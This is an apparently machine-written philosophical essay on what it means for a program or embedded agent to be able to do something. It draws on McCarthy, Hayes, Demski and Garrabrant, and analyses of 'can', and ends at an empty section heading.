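# What an embedded agent can do: ability statements and affordances in programs and formal models

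## What is puzzling about saying that a program can do something it will not do?

An ability statement is a statement that an agent can perform an action or bring about a result. Examples are "she can play the sonata" and "the program can castle". An agent, here, is anything that selects actions, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. Philosophers have argued about ability statements for centuries, mostly because of their bearing on free will. Researchers in artificial intelligence took them up later because a machine that reasons about what to do needs some account of what it can do.

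An ordinary program started in a given situation will do exactly one thing, and anyone with its code and enough time can find out what. The program can clearly do that one thing, but it is much less clear what it would mean to say that it can do something else. The problem is worse for an embedded agent, which is part of the environment it acts on and follows the same laws as the rest of that environment.

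### A five, a ten and a short program

Two banknotes lie on a table, and a program selects which one to take. In outline:

```
agent(payoff_5, payoff_10):
    if payoff_5 > payoff_10:  return "take 5"
    else:                     return "take 10"

world():
    action = agent(5, 10)
    if action == "take 5":    return 5
    if action == "take 10":   return 10
```

The upper block is the agent's source code. The lower block is a world program, which computes the outcome of a situation and calls the agent's program along the way. `world()` returns 10 every time it runs.

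It is hard to see how the program could have taken the five, because no correct run of the same code on the same two inputs ends in "take 5". The code and the fact that 5 is less than 10 together imply that `agent(5, 10)` equals "take 10", so this result is about as necessary as a fact of arithmetic. Different laws of physics might make a computer execute the code badly, but they would not change what the code returns when executed correctly.

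Yet the program is worth having because its computation uses the payoff of the five, which it does not take. If the comparison were removed, leaving only `return "take 10"`, the result on this table would be the same. But the shortened program would give the wrong answer on a table where the five pays 20 (because a collector wants it, say).

Chess programs do the same thing on a larger scale. The computer scientist McCarthy (2000) describes the usual design, in which the program lists the available moves, tries each in turn, scores it and plays the move with the highest score. Most of the computation is spent on moves the program will not make. McCarthy credits a chess program with a little free will, and a car with none, because the program considers alternatives. He took his motto from his four-year-old daughter, Sarah: "I can, but I won't." The motto seems to fit the toy program, which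 can take the five but won't.

If we treat the claim that a program can do something it will not do as a harmless falsehood, we lose our grounds for criticizing the program's choices. Schwarz observes in *The Mystery of Agency* that "ought" seems to imply both "can" and "can't do better": if moving the rook would be better, it is hardly true that a chess player ought to move the bishop. Suppose a programmer reverses a comparison by mistake, so the program takes the five instead of a larger amount. If a program can do only what it will do, five was the most it could get and we could not fault its choice, though anyone asked to debug it would disagree.

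### What determinism takes away

As a first approximation, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines determinism as the thesis that the laws of nature are deterministic rather than probabilistic and cover everything. Schwarz uses a more precise version, on which any two worlds that perfectly obey the laws are alike at all times or at none. The complete state of such a world at one moment, together with the laws, therefore fixes its entire history.

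According to an old argument, nothing a person can do today would make any difference to the distant past or the laws of nature. If the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together allow only one continuation, so it seems that the only choice anyone can make is the one they will make. Schwarz thinks that compatibilists, who hold that free will and determinism can both be real, have no quick way out, because the puzzle is less about freedom than about having more than one option at all.

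Adding chance does little to solve the puzzle. The philosophers Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett, in a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, call computers "marvels of determinism" and give the example of a random-number generator that produces the same "random" digits each time the machine reboots. With a truly random source, the toy program would sometimes take the five, but it would then be a different program, and this would not show that the original could have taken the five. Schwarz also notes that it makes little sense to ask what a chance process *should* do. McCarthy makes the point with the political example of East Germany, which denied its citizens choices but did not deny them whatever freedom quantum mechanics might supply.

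### Policies, counterfactuals and possibilities

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each observation or history. The toy program's policy is to take the five if it pays more and the ten otherwise. Someone who insists that the program can take the five may only mean that this action appears in its policy. That is true, but it concerns a different situation, in which the five pays more.

Two programs with different source code can share a policy. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2002) gives the example of noughts and crosses. The usual program works through the available moves, but there are few enough positions that another program could look each one up in a table and play exactly the same game. Ken Thompson built table-driven chess programs for endings with five or fewer pieces. McCarthy ascribes free will, in his deliberately thin sense, only to programs that compare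 alternatives, so for him the inner structure matters as well as the behaviour. His criterion concerns which programs make choices, and leaves open whether the table-driven program *can* play the moves that its table leaves out.

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would have happened if something had been otherwise. For example, "If the program had taken the five, it would have got 5" seems obviously right, because the second-last line of the world program appears to give that result. The difficulty is that, with the code as it stands, "if `agent(5, 10)` had returned 'take 5'" is closer to "if 5 had been greater than 10" than to "if the bus had been late", which describes something that could have happened. A conditional whose "if" part could not be true is called a counterpossible or, in writing on decision theory, a logical counterfactual.

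Counterfactuals are used in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to describe what an action would lead to, and the other is to explain the word "can" itself. On the counterfactual reading of an ability statement, an agent can do something if it would do it under some condition, such as if it tried. On the modal reading, an agent can do something if there is a possible course of events in which it does.

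Whether a course of events is possible depends on what we hold fixed. The rules of chess allow twenty opening moves, but only one is possible if we also hold fixed the code and settings of a particular deterministic program.

"May" can also express mere ignorance. McCarthy imagines superhuman Martians who predict a chess program's move by following its electronics, while a human spectator can only rule out the obviously disastrous moves and say that the program may make either of two others. The Martians do not need the spectator's "may". But the program is in something like the spectator's position with regard to itself, because it does not have its output until it has finished computing. McCarthy concludes that a program that decides by reasoning is right to count as achievable anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. One might accept this as sound engineering and still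 doubt that an agent's ignorance of its own choice could make an ability statement true.

### Abilities, options and affordances

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes *general* from *specific* abilities with the example of a trained tennis player. When she stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, she has everything she needs to serve, so she has the specific ability to do it. If she is miles from any court without a racquet, she keeps only the general ability, which comes from her training. A chess program likewise has the general ability to play chess while no game is in progress. Whether it can castle now is a question of specific ability, and depends on whether the king and rook have already moved, what stands between them, and which squares the opponent attacks.

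Advice and decisions depend on the specific kind of ability. In Schwarz's example, Jones is lost in the woods and knows how to navigate with his phone, but the battery is flat. It would be absurd to insist that he ought to consult the map on it. An option here is an action open to an agent in a particular decision, so using the phone is not one of Jones's options.

The toy program has the general ability to take the five, since it does so when offered payoffs of 20 and 10. The puzzle is whether it has the specific ability to take the five at this table, with these payoffs. The note is within reach and not fixed in place, and only its own way of selecting keeps the program from taking it. Philosophers disagree about which kind of ability is more basic. Some analyze specific ability as general ability plus an opportunity, while others analyze general ability as a specific ability that one has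 across a range of circumstances. On the first view, the program seems to have the specific ability, provided that a note within reach counts as an opportunity for a program that is certain to leave it there.

Abilities belong to agents, so a glass has none, although it affords drinking. The word "affordance" comes from the psychologist J. J. Gibson, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the edibility of an apple and the walkability of a trail as examples. As a working definition, an affordance is an action that a situation makes available to a particular agent. A table with a banknote on it affords a robot with a gripper the action of taking the note, but does not afford this to a program that can only print text. If the robot is moved to an empty room, it keeps its general ability to pick up banknotes. The affordance either remains with the table or ceases to exist, depending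 on whether one counts it as a property of the thing, of the agent or of the two together.

### Alexei and Emmy

The toy program receives two payoffs, each matched to an action, and only has to return one of two labels. Its programmer decided in advance what the actions were and what each was worth.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain what this convenience hides by means of two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function: button presses go in, pixels come out. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is nowhere in it. To choose well, he runs through the inputs and picks the one with the best output. Theorists write this as

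arg max *f*(*a*), for *a* in *Actions*,

which means: from the set *Actions*, return the *a* for which *f*(*a*) is highest. Both the set and the function come with the model. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic: they stand outside their environment, and fixed inputs and outputs join them to it. Their specimen from the technical literature is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI weighs up every computable environment while being uncomputable itself, so it could not be a part of any world that it considers.

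Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no controller, and her world is not a function with a slot for her button presses. Which action she takes is one more fact about the environment, and as she only ever takes one, it is hard to say what choosing a better action than the rest would consist in. Self-knowledge makes matters worse. Suppose Emmy works out that she will take the ten, and then tries to value the five in the standard way, by asking how probable each result is given that she takes the five. The probability of a result *B* given an action *A* is P(*A* and *B*) divided by P(*A*). For an action she is certain not to take, that comes to 0/0. (An agent that looks for proofs about its actions instead can run into a different trap: a logically correct proof that if it takes the ten it gets nothing, where the "if" statement is true only because the agent takes the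 five.)

The agent boundary is the line between an agent and its environment in a model. Alexei's boundary is at his controller, but Emmy's is unclear. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots, Emmy Model 1 and Emmy Model 2, with the same source code and the same experiences, and ask whether the first should act as though her decisions controlled both robots. The answer depends on where we draw the agent boundary.

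Engineers give real robots a list of actions. Schwarz sketches a design in which the robot selects among primitive motor commands, *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on, each tied to a wire. *X*₂ normally raises the left arm, but if the robot is standing beside a wall, it presses the arm against the wall. So even a complete list of commands is not enough to determine whether the robot can raise its arm now. Whoever connected the wires had also already decided where to draw the boundary between the part of the robot that chooses and everything else. A dualistic model takes such a list as given, but in a model of an embedded agent, nothing in the world is labeled "agent" or "input", so the modeler needs a reason to count one set of events as the agent's options and leave out the rest.

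From outside, anyone can see that the five is worth less than the ten, so the difficulty can look like one that theorists have created for themselves. Demski and Garrabrant grant that the right counterfactuals are easy to write down from there, but suspect that this is because the outside view is itself dualistic. Whoever poses the problem describes the table first, then plugs in an agent, and tries another if that one does badly. This already splits the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole in it, which is most of what writing down the counterfactuals requires. Emmy cannot look up that split, since it is not an observable fact from inside. Demski and Garrabrant allow that there may be no correct counterfactuals and that agents may just make them up. They deny that this clears up the mystery, because people do manage to take the ten, and calling their counterfactuals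 subjective does not explain what they are doing when they manage it.

It is unclear what would make it true that the program can take the five. Candidates include facts about its code, the table, or other programs that might have run in its place, and the mere fact that it has not finished computing. It is also unclear whether the statement is a counterfactual, about what would happen if some condition held, or a modal claim that there is a possible course of events in which the program takes the five. Affordances are also hard to define for an agent like Emmy, because defining them as "what the situation offers the agent" assumes that we can already tell the agent from the situation.

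## Does "can" mean "would if it tried" or "possibly does"?

A swimmer on a riverbank says that she can get to the other side. Her friends may take this as a prediction with a condition attached: if she tried to swim across, she would get there. The conditional analysis of ability turns the prediction into a definition:

*S* can do *A* if and only if *S* would do *A* if *S* tried to.

The idea that "can" means "would if it tried" goes back to Hume, though some philosophers write "chose", "decided" or "intended" instead of "tried". G. E. Moore used it in 1912 to defend the view that determinism need not deprive anyone of the power to act otherwise. Even if the past and the laws of nature settle that the swimmer stays on the bank, it may be true that she would have crossed if she had chosen to. Moore suggested that this may be all we mean when we say that she could have crossed.

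Philosophers often follow Robert Stalnaker in checking a conditional of this kind. They find the possible world most like ours in which the "if" part is true, and see whether the "then" part is true there. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) uses this method to show what the conditional analysis gets right. Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, wants to take a grown-up's turn because, she says, she can hit the bullseye. It is possible that she will hit it, but it is far from clear that she would if she tried, and we are just as reluctant to agree that she can. She certainly can utter the sentence "The world is everything that is the case". That would be an odd thing for a small child to say, but she would manage it if she tried.

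### Larry, Jones and the bubble wrap

Keith Lehrer gave a counterexample to the "would if it tried" reading in 1968. Larry has a pathological phobia of red candy, and someone offers him a bowl of it. Nothing could induce him to try to take a piece, so it seems false that he can. But in the world most like ours in which he tries, he presumably has no phobia and gets his candy. The conditional "Larry would take a piece if he tried" is therefore true, even though the statement that he can take one is false.

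Mandelkern and colleagues are not quite convinced that the conditional is true of a man with such a phobia. A variant about a man in a coma is harder to dismiss. If he had tried to take a walk, he would have been conscious and so would have walked, yet he plainly cannot take a walk while comatose. The analysis leaves out whether the agent can try. Adding "and *S* can try to" would fix this, but it would define "can" in terms of itself.

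J. L. Austin, in his 1956 lecture "Ifs and Cans", attacked the analysis from the other direction, using a golfer who tries and fails. In the version that Mandelkern and colleagues give, Jones, a skilled player, misses an easy shot onto the green. He may still have been able to make it. But because he did try, the most similar world in which he tries is our own, where he missed, so the definition implies that he was not able to. People can also do some things only without trying. David, who is healthy, can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and spoil it. One could choose a different "most similar" world to fit each case, but then the "if" in the definition would no longer be the "if" we understand, and the definition would explain nothing.

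Sometimes an obstacle masks an ability. Suppose a vase is in bubble wrap that its owner has no means of removing. It would survive if she dropped it, so on the conditional analysis she cannot break it by dropping it. Mandelkern and colleagues accept that she lacks the specific ability but say that she keeps the general one, since vases are not normally padded. Other philosophers hold that abilities are dispositions, as fragility is. A fragile glass stays fragile in its packing, and an ability could likewise survive whatever stops it from showing. These philosophers usually propose that an ability to do *A* is a disposition to do *A* when trying to. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, show that this proposal inherits some of the old problems, as might be expected since it still refers to trying. For example, Larry may well be disposed to get the candy whenever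 he tries.

The conditional analysis is also wrong about what people cannot help doing. John steps into an elevator with two buttons, one for the ground floor and one for the basement. An electrician has swapped the wires, so each button takes him to the other floor. If John tried to avoid the ground floor, he would press the basement button and arrive at the ground floor, so the analysis implies that he cannot avoid it. By the same reasoning, he cannot avoid the basement either, although he will end up in only one of the two.

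### What trying could be for a program

Nothing in the toy program obviously counts as trying, though the comparison perhaps comes closest. Suppose the program tries to take the five when `payoff_5 > payoff_10` is true. Whenever that happens, the program goes on to take the five, so it seems that it can. But the payoffs are 5 and 10, and 5 could not have been greater than 10, so the comparison must be false. The program is therefore in a worse position than Larry, who might have grown up without his phobia.

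In Stalnaker's theory, as in most others, a conditional with an impossible "if" part is trivially true. So "if the comparison had come out true on these payoffs, the program would have taken the five" is true, but so is "if the comparison had come out true on these payoffs, the program would not have taken the five".

Alternatively, trying to take the five could mean returning "take 5". Whether the attempt succeeds would then depend on the world program, which does pay 5 for that string. This reading is useful for checking whether something in the world, such as glue holding the note to the table, would block the action. But we learn little about the agent from it, because the answer is the same for any program at this table, including the shortened one, `return "take 10"`. It also leaves open how a fixed function could have returned a different string, and what else would then have been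 different.

### Some possible course of events

The possibility analysis, the main rival to the conditional analysis, makes no reference to trying. On this view, *S* can do *A* if *S* does *A* in at least one possible world that agrees with ours on the relevant facts.

The linguist Angelika Kratzer gave the possibility analysis its standard form in 1977 and 1981, as part of a general account of words such as "can", "may" and "must". In her semantics, the conversational context supplies circumstances to hold fixed and a standard for ranking the possible worlds that share them. "*S* can do *A*" is true if *S* does *A* in at least one of the top-ranked worlds. If the standard is a set of rules, "can" expresses permission, as in "you can park here". Mandelkern and colleagues explain that, for abilities, semanticists usually hold fixed the agent's circumstances and certain intrinsic features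 of the agent.

Since context determines which facts we hold fixed, the same sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another. David Lewis observed that "John can speak Greek" may mean that John is fluent, or only that he has the physical and mental equipment to learn it, which an ape lacks. This kind of possibility is compatible with determinism as long as the facts we hold fixed do not specify the complete state of the world.

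Whether the toy program can take the five depends on whether its source code counts as one of its intrinsic features. If we hold the code and the payoffs fixed, the program takes the ten in every remaining world. If we hold fixed only its gripper's reach and the two labels it is built to return, the five is taken in some worlds, but only by a different program. For people, a rough working rule is to hold strength and training fixed and let intentions vary. That rule doesn't help here, because the program's single comparison is both its skill and its inclination.

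### A lucky bullseye and a pack of cards

Kenny (1976), in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, argued that abilities do not obey the same logic as possibility. In the usual logics of possibility, whatever actually happens is possible. But a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in his life without being able to hit it. In those logics, if it is possible that *p* or *q*, then it is also possible that *p* or possible that *q*. But someone with a shuffled pack of cards lying face down can draw a card that is red or black, since every card is one or the other, and yet may be able neither to draw a red one at will nor to draw a black one at will. Any analysis on which "can" means "does so in at least one of the candidate worlds" implies both rules, provided that our own world is among the candidates.

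A defender of the possibility analysis may reply to the darts case that "can" has a weak sense, as in "it can happen that he hits the bullseye". Mandelkern and colleagues agree, and they accept that the analysis is right about this sense. But they argue that "I'm able to hit the bullseye" does not have this sense, so the analysis still does not explain ability.

They also consider ways to exclude the worlds where Susie hits the bullseye. One is to exclude abnormal worlds, but a child's bullseye is unlikely rather than abnormal. If it does count as abnormal, then so does a child's remark that the world is everything that is the case, and Susie clearly can make that remark. Another is to rank worlds by how many of her real abilities Susie exercises in them, but she may exercise as many of them as she likes in a world where her dart happens to hit the bullseye.

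Some philosophers require instead that *S* do *A* in all of the relevant worlds. This rules out the lucky bullseye, but it makes "can" too strong and "cannot but" too weak. "Ginger cannot but eat another cookie" would mean only that Ginger eats another cookie in some of the worlds, which falls short of compulsion.

The card case is also awkward for Stalnaker's method, because in the single most similar world where Leo draws a card, the card has one color. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that "Leo can draw a red card now" is neither definitely true nor definitely false, and likewise for black, while "Leo can draw a red card or Leo can draw a black card" is definitely true, because one half of it is true however we settle which color he would draw. This saves the rule for "or" but conflicts with Kenny's judgment that Leo *lacks* the ability to draw a red card.

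Their other reply is about general ability, which they explain as specific ability in a suitable share of normal situations. Leo may have the specific ability to draw a red or black card in most of these situations, but have neither the ability to draw red in most of them nor the ability to draw black in most of them. So the rule fails for general abilities, as Kenny thought it should.

Fusco's *Agential Free Choice* takes another approach, which combines a modal account of agency with a margin of error and is meant to fit Kenny's dartboard cases. Intuitively, a player's control is limited by the precision of her aim. She may be sure of hitting the board but unable to aim precisely enough to be sure of hitting a particular part of it.

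### An available action that would do it

Mandelkern and colleagues keep something from both analyses. Their own proposal, which they call the act conditional analysis, is as follows:

*S* can do *A* if and only if there is some action *B*, practically available to *S*, such that *S* would do *A* if *S* tried to do *B*.

*B* need not be the same action as *A*. David can breathe normally because he could try something else, such as working on a paper, that would not disturb his breathing. Jones aimed to the left of a tree and missed because a freak gust of wind carried the ball away. He was able to make the shot because he would have made it if he had tried to aim to the right of the tree. John can avoid the ground floor because he can press the ground-floor button, which would take him to the basement. Someone cannot help doing *A* only if *every* available action would lead to *A*. For example,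 a chess player cannot avoid losing her queen if she loses it whichever move she tries.

The proposal combines a possibility claim with a conditional. "There is some available action" is a possibility claim, though it ranges over actions rather than over worlds, as in Kratzer's semantics. "*S* would do *A* if *S* tried to do *B*" is a counterfactual. Logics of strategy have a similar two-part form, in which there is a choice that ensures the result whatever else happens. On this proposal, ability is stronger than mere possibility because the conditional must also hold. The proposal also differs from the original conditional analysis because the possibility part can rule out an action regardless of what would happen if the agent tried it. Mandelkern and colleagues handle Larry's case this way. If we cannot even entertain the idea of his trying to take the candy, then taking it is not available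 to him, even though he would succeed if he tried.

Much now depends on the word "available", which Mandelkern and colleagues explain with an example from Timothy Williamson. Lizzie has one chance to press one of a hundred buttons, and exactly one, say the seventh, wins a prize. She can press the seventh button, and if she did she would win, but most of us hesitate to say that she can win. If the buttons were on the console of a falling plane and the crew asked who could turn on the autopilot, it would be wrong for her to answer "I can". They propose, as a rule of thumb, that an action is available to *S*, relative to a goal, if *S* could reasonably conclude in favor of doing it. Among other things, *S* must know that the action is a way of achieving or avoiding the goal, and Lizzie does not know this about pressing the seventh button.

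A bystander who has seen the wiring may still say that Lizzie can win and just has to press the seventh button. Mandelkern and colleagues therefore distinguish a subjective reading of "can", which depends on what the agent knows about her situation, from an objective one, which depends on all the relevant facts. Even the objective reading requires more than possibility. Suppose the darts are slightly heavier than usual and nobody has noticed. An expert player can hit the bullseye in the objective sense, because a throw within his skill would do it. Adjusting for the weight would not bring such a throw within Susie's skill.

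The distinction between objective and subjective ability also applies to Kenny's case if a program draws from a pack shuffled by a seeded random-number generator. There is a fact about which card is on top, so we cannot say that the matter is indefinite. If the top card is red, the program can draw a red card in the objective sense. It can do so in the subjective sense only if it has worked through the generator and knows which card is on top.

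Mandelkern and colleagues concede that what an agent is able to do may affect what it would be reasonable for the agent to conclude, so their account may be circular. They reply that they want to clarify the meaning of "can" and do not claim to reduce ability to something else. That is a fair reply for an account of meaning, but the circularity matters for the toy program because the rule of thumb itself contains the word "could". For this program, concluding in favor of the five is the same as returning "take 5", so to apply the rule we would already need to know whether the program could return "take 5" on this table, which is what we wanted to find out.

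Their account of what people can do carries over rather well to programs. John declines a dinner invitation by saying "I'm not able to go", because he has decided to see a movie. This can be true, since dinner is not available to someone who is sticking to his decision. If his friend answers that of course he is able to come and should skip the movie, her statement now seems true, because she has put dinner back among the available actions. Someone who says that the toy program cannot take the five, because it always takes the larger note, is talking as John does. A programmer who says that it can take the five but is written to prefer the ten is talking like the friend. On this account, both statements can be true, each in its own conversation. Unlike John, though, the program has no step at which it could reconsider.

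Critics have made the same point about human agents. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that the act conditional analysis does not escape the objection from agents who cannot try. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, find that the best recent conditional theories take the ability to perform basic actions for granted. They think this may be acceptable in a theory of what ability sentences mean but is worrying in a theory of what ability is. Maier (2013), in *The Agentive Modalities*, explicitly takes the decision theorist's notion of an option as primitive and uses it to explain the other notions. For the toy program, that would mean starting from the programmer's list of two options, "take 5" and "take 10".

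A remaining difficulty is that some things have abilities but never try anything. An elevator can carry three thousand pounds, and a rock can tip a balance. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that other people do the trying in such cases. Enough normal agents can make the elevator carry the load by filling it and pressing a button. A user would have to rewrite the toy program's code to make it take the five with the payoffs left at 5 and 10.

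### Language models that "try"

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the conditional analysis to trained systems. Their main example is the language model, a program that continues a text one word or fragment of a word at a time. They argue that people who test such models use a version of the possibility analysis, on which a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some conditions. The reliability requirement excludes a model that picks every word at random and is occasionally right, but it doesn't exclude one that is reliably right by coincidence. If testers asked only for 23 + 34, a model instructed to answer "57" to everything would be right every time.

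Harding and Sharadin therefore propose that a model has a capability if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". By "trying" they mean only that the output is best explained as directed at the task. One test is to change the question. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 but not when "plus" replaces "+". They do not claim that this test fits every task or settles what is going on inside the model.

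This thin notion of trying lets Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what it usually does. If a filter blocked every harmful answer, the model would keep its general capability to produce such answers and lose only the capability to do so behind that filter, much as the bubble wrap leaves its owner able to break vases. Lehrer's problem returns if further training results in a model that would never try to produce hate speech, however cleverly a user asked. They are inclined to say that such a model has lost the ability, although it might succeed if it tried. They suggest borrowing the idea of an available action if necessary, and measuring availability by the probability that the model will produce text that counts as the action. The toy program returns "take 5" on this table with probability zero, so by that measure taking the five is not available to it.

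More recent work on testing adopts parts of this account or avoids it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the definition and the distinction between having a capability and showing it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses no conditional and counts a task as within a model's capability if the probability of success is above a threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. By that standard, a model that would succeed if it tried but always declines is incapable. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) defends talk of capabilities on the ground that it helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do, whether or not it corresponds to anything real inside the model.

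## What can an automaton do if its outputs are replaced by free inputs?

Three decades before his paper on free will, McCarthy and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes defined "can" without referring to trying, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted to build a program that would decide what to do by comparing the results of the things it could do. Such a program needs an exact definition of "can", and must be able to show that it has alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine".

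They describe the world as a system of automata. Each automaton has a finite number of states, and time moves in whole steps. An automaton's present state and the signals reaching it determine its next state, while its present state alone determines the signals it sends. A room with people in it might be a system with one automaton for each person and one or more for everything else. If no signals arrive from outside the system, its starting state determines everything that follows.

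### Cutting the output lines

Call the whole system *S* and the part we are interested in *p*. To find out what *p* can do, we disconnect every signal line that leaves *p* and turn the loose ends into inputs, so that we can send whatever we like along them. McCarthy and Hayes call the altered system *S*ₚ. It has the same possible states as *S*, and every other rule stays as it was. Let *s* be the present state and let π be some condition on the state of the system, such as "the box is under the bananas". Then:

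can(*p*, π, *s*) holds if and only if some sequence of signals on the cut lines would eventually take *S*ₚ from *s* to a state that satisfies π.

Their example has three automata, with states *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, and three signals. In plain text:

```
a1(t+1) = a1(t) + s2(t)
a2(t+1) = a2(t) + s1(t) + 2*s3(t)
a3(t+1) = 0 if a3(t) = 0, otherwise a3(t) + 1

s1(t) = 2 if a1(t) = 0, otherwise 1
s2(t) = 1
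s3(t) = 0 if a3(t) = 0, otherwise 1
```

Automaton 1 sends *s*₁ to automaton 2, and automaton 3 sends *s*₃ to automaton 2. The signal *s*₂ is always 1 and only moves automaton 1 along. (Counters that grow forever are not strictly finite, but the example needs only the first few steps.)

Suppose all three automata start in state 0. Automaton 1 sends a 2 and automaton 3 sends a 0, so automaton 2 goes to state 2. By then automaton 1 has left state 0, so it sends a 1 at every later step. Automaton 2 therefore goes on to states 3, 4, 5 and so on, and is never in state 1.

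If we cut the line that carries *s*₁ and send a 1 in its place at the first step, automaton 2 goes from state 0 to state 1. So automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, although it won't do so.

Automaton 3 can't. If we cut its line instead, automaton 1 is still connected and sends its 2 at the first step. Whatever we send in place of *s*₃ is doubled and added to that 2, so automaton 2 jumps to state 2 or higher and can never come down again.

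| State of automaton 2 at time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Line from automaton 1 cut, 1 sent at every step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Line from automaton 3 cut, 0 sent at every step | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Line from automaton 3 cut, 1 sent at every step | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The result for automaton 3 depends on which signals we may send. When McCarthy returned to the example in 2000, he used natural numbers for all the signals, which rules out negative ones. If the line could carry −1, automaton 3 could do it in two steps. Sending −1 would cancel the incoming 2 and hold automaton 2 at 0, and sending 0 at the next step would let the 1 from automaton 1 through. The definition therefore leaves the agent's options to whoever writes the model, who sets them by deciding which signals each line can carry.

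The same operation works on the toy program. We delete the call to `agent(5, 10)` in the world program and supply `action` from outside. The remaining function returns 5 for "take 5" and 10 for "take 10", so the program can take the five. This does not require supposing that `agent(5, 10)` returns anything but "take 10". The agent's code may still run and return that string, but nothing uses it. In Demski and Garrabrant's story, deleting the call turns Emmy's world into Alexei's.

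### Signals from outside

So far the system has been closed. If signals also arrive from outside, whether *p* succeeds may depend on them, and McCarthy and Hayes offer two definitions:

- canₐ: there is one fixed sequence of outputs from *p* that achieves the goal whatever signals arrive from outside.
- can_b: there is some automaton that would achieve the goal in *p*'s place whatever signals arrive from outside. Its outputs may depend on the signals that reach it.

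If *p* can do something in the canₐ sense, it can also do it in the can_b sense, because an automaton can ignore its inputs. The converse fails. Suppose a signal from outside the system determines which of Lizzie's hundred buttons wins. No single button wins for every signal, so she can't win in the canₐ sense. If a lamp lights up above the winning button, she can win in the can_b sense, because an automaton in her place could press the button under the lamp. Without the lamp, she can't win in either sense.

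If the winning button is part of the state *s* instead, the original definition applies, and Lizzie can win because there is a signal that presses the seventh button. This matches what Mandelkern and colleagues call the objective reading of "can". The choice to treat a fact as part of the state or as an outside signal therefore plays part of the role that knowledge plays in their account. In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes did not know which of the two definitions was better. By 2000 McCarthy expected both to be useful.

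### An ability of the position

Once we cut *p*'s output lines, *p*'s rule for choosing outputs has no effect on the rest of the system. Any other automaton with the same connections can therefore do the same things. The definition of can_b makes this explicit by referring to "some automaton put in place of *p*". McCarthy and Hayes conclude that "can" is a function of the automaton's place in the system, which they admit is somewhat counterintuitive.

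Replacing outputs with free inputs gives a sensible result for the programmer who reversed a comparison by mistake. His program can take the larger amount, because a program in its position could, so we can fault it for taking five. But the program that compares the payoffs has the same abilities at this table as the shortened program, `return "take 10"`, and as a program that chooses by the length of the banknote's serial number.

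McCarthy treats the difference between such programs separately, by considering what an agent knows about the set of results it can achieve. Unlike the set itself, this knowledge depends on the agent's internal structure. A chess player might know that he can give checkmate in three moves because he has read it in the newspaper's chess column, and still not have worked out how.

The 1969 definition allows an exception that its examples do not show. When the condition π concerns the state of *p* itself, what *p* can do depends partly on how it is built. In the three-automaton system, automaton 1 counts upward whatever we send along the cut line, so it cannot return itself to state 0. A different automaton in the same position might be able to reset itself.

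### Joints, nerves and an organ of will

People in the same place can differ in what they can do, like a weightlifter and a child in front of the same barbell. To account for this, McCarthy and Hayes divide a person into several automata in a row and ask where along the row to replace outputs with free inputs.

Suppose we treat the movements of a man's joints as free inputs. We can then find out whether he can fit through a given hole, since that depends on his size and shape. But we must also accept that he can jump over a building or run at top speed for an hour, because some joint movements would have these results.

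Suppose we cut further in, where nerve impulses leave the spinal cord for the muscles. His muscles now count as part of the outside world, and they are too weak for him to jump over the building. But he can ride a unicycle, even if he has never been on one, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright.

To account for what a person has learned, we have to cut even further in. McCarthy and Hayes imagine an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the main part of the brain, which holds his factual knowledge and tries to carry them out. If we cut between the two, he cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because he does not know it, but he can dial that particular sequence of digits.

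The definition does not obviously give both answers, because if he can decide to dial those digits, some sequence of decisions makes the President's telephone ring, and the definition requires nothing more. We can get both answers by treating the President's choice of number as an outside signal that does not reach him. Then no single sequence of digits is right for every possible number, so he can't dial the President's number in the canₐ or the can_b sense, though he can still dial any particular digits that we name. We also need to set a deadline, or he could dial every possible number in turn. Similarly, treating small tremors in Susie's arm as outside signals would stop her lucky bullseye from counting as something she can do.

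McCarthy later added that an organ of will has no precise definition and presumably does not correspond to any specific part of the brain, but may be useful as an approximate idea.

Some uses of "can" don't fit any of the three cuts. McCarthy and Hayes give the example "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings". The obstacle is in the deciding, which is on the agent's side of every cut, so replacing the outputs bypasses it. The same happens with Larry's phobia of red candy. If we choose his nerve signals, or even his decisions, we can make him take a piece, so he counts as able to. A man in a coma counts as able to walk if we cut at the nerves. These cases were also problems for the conditional analysis, and the automaton definition gets them wrong for much the same reason, because applying it means removing whatever prevents the agent from acting and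 then checking whether the action would succeed.

We could keep narrowing the notion of "can" until a person can do only what he actually does. McCarthy and Hayes point out that the word would then be superfluous. They see no need to choose a single best notion, since each is useful in some cases and a speaker may use two in one sentence.

### Two Martians and a counting argument

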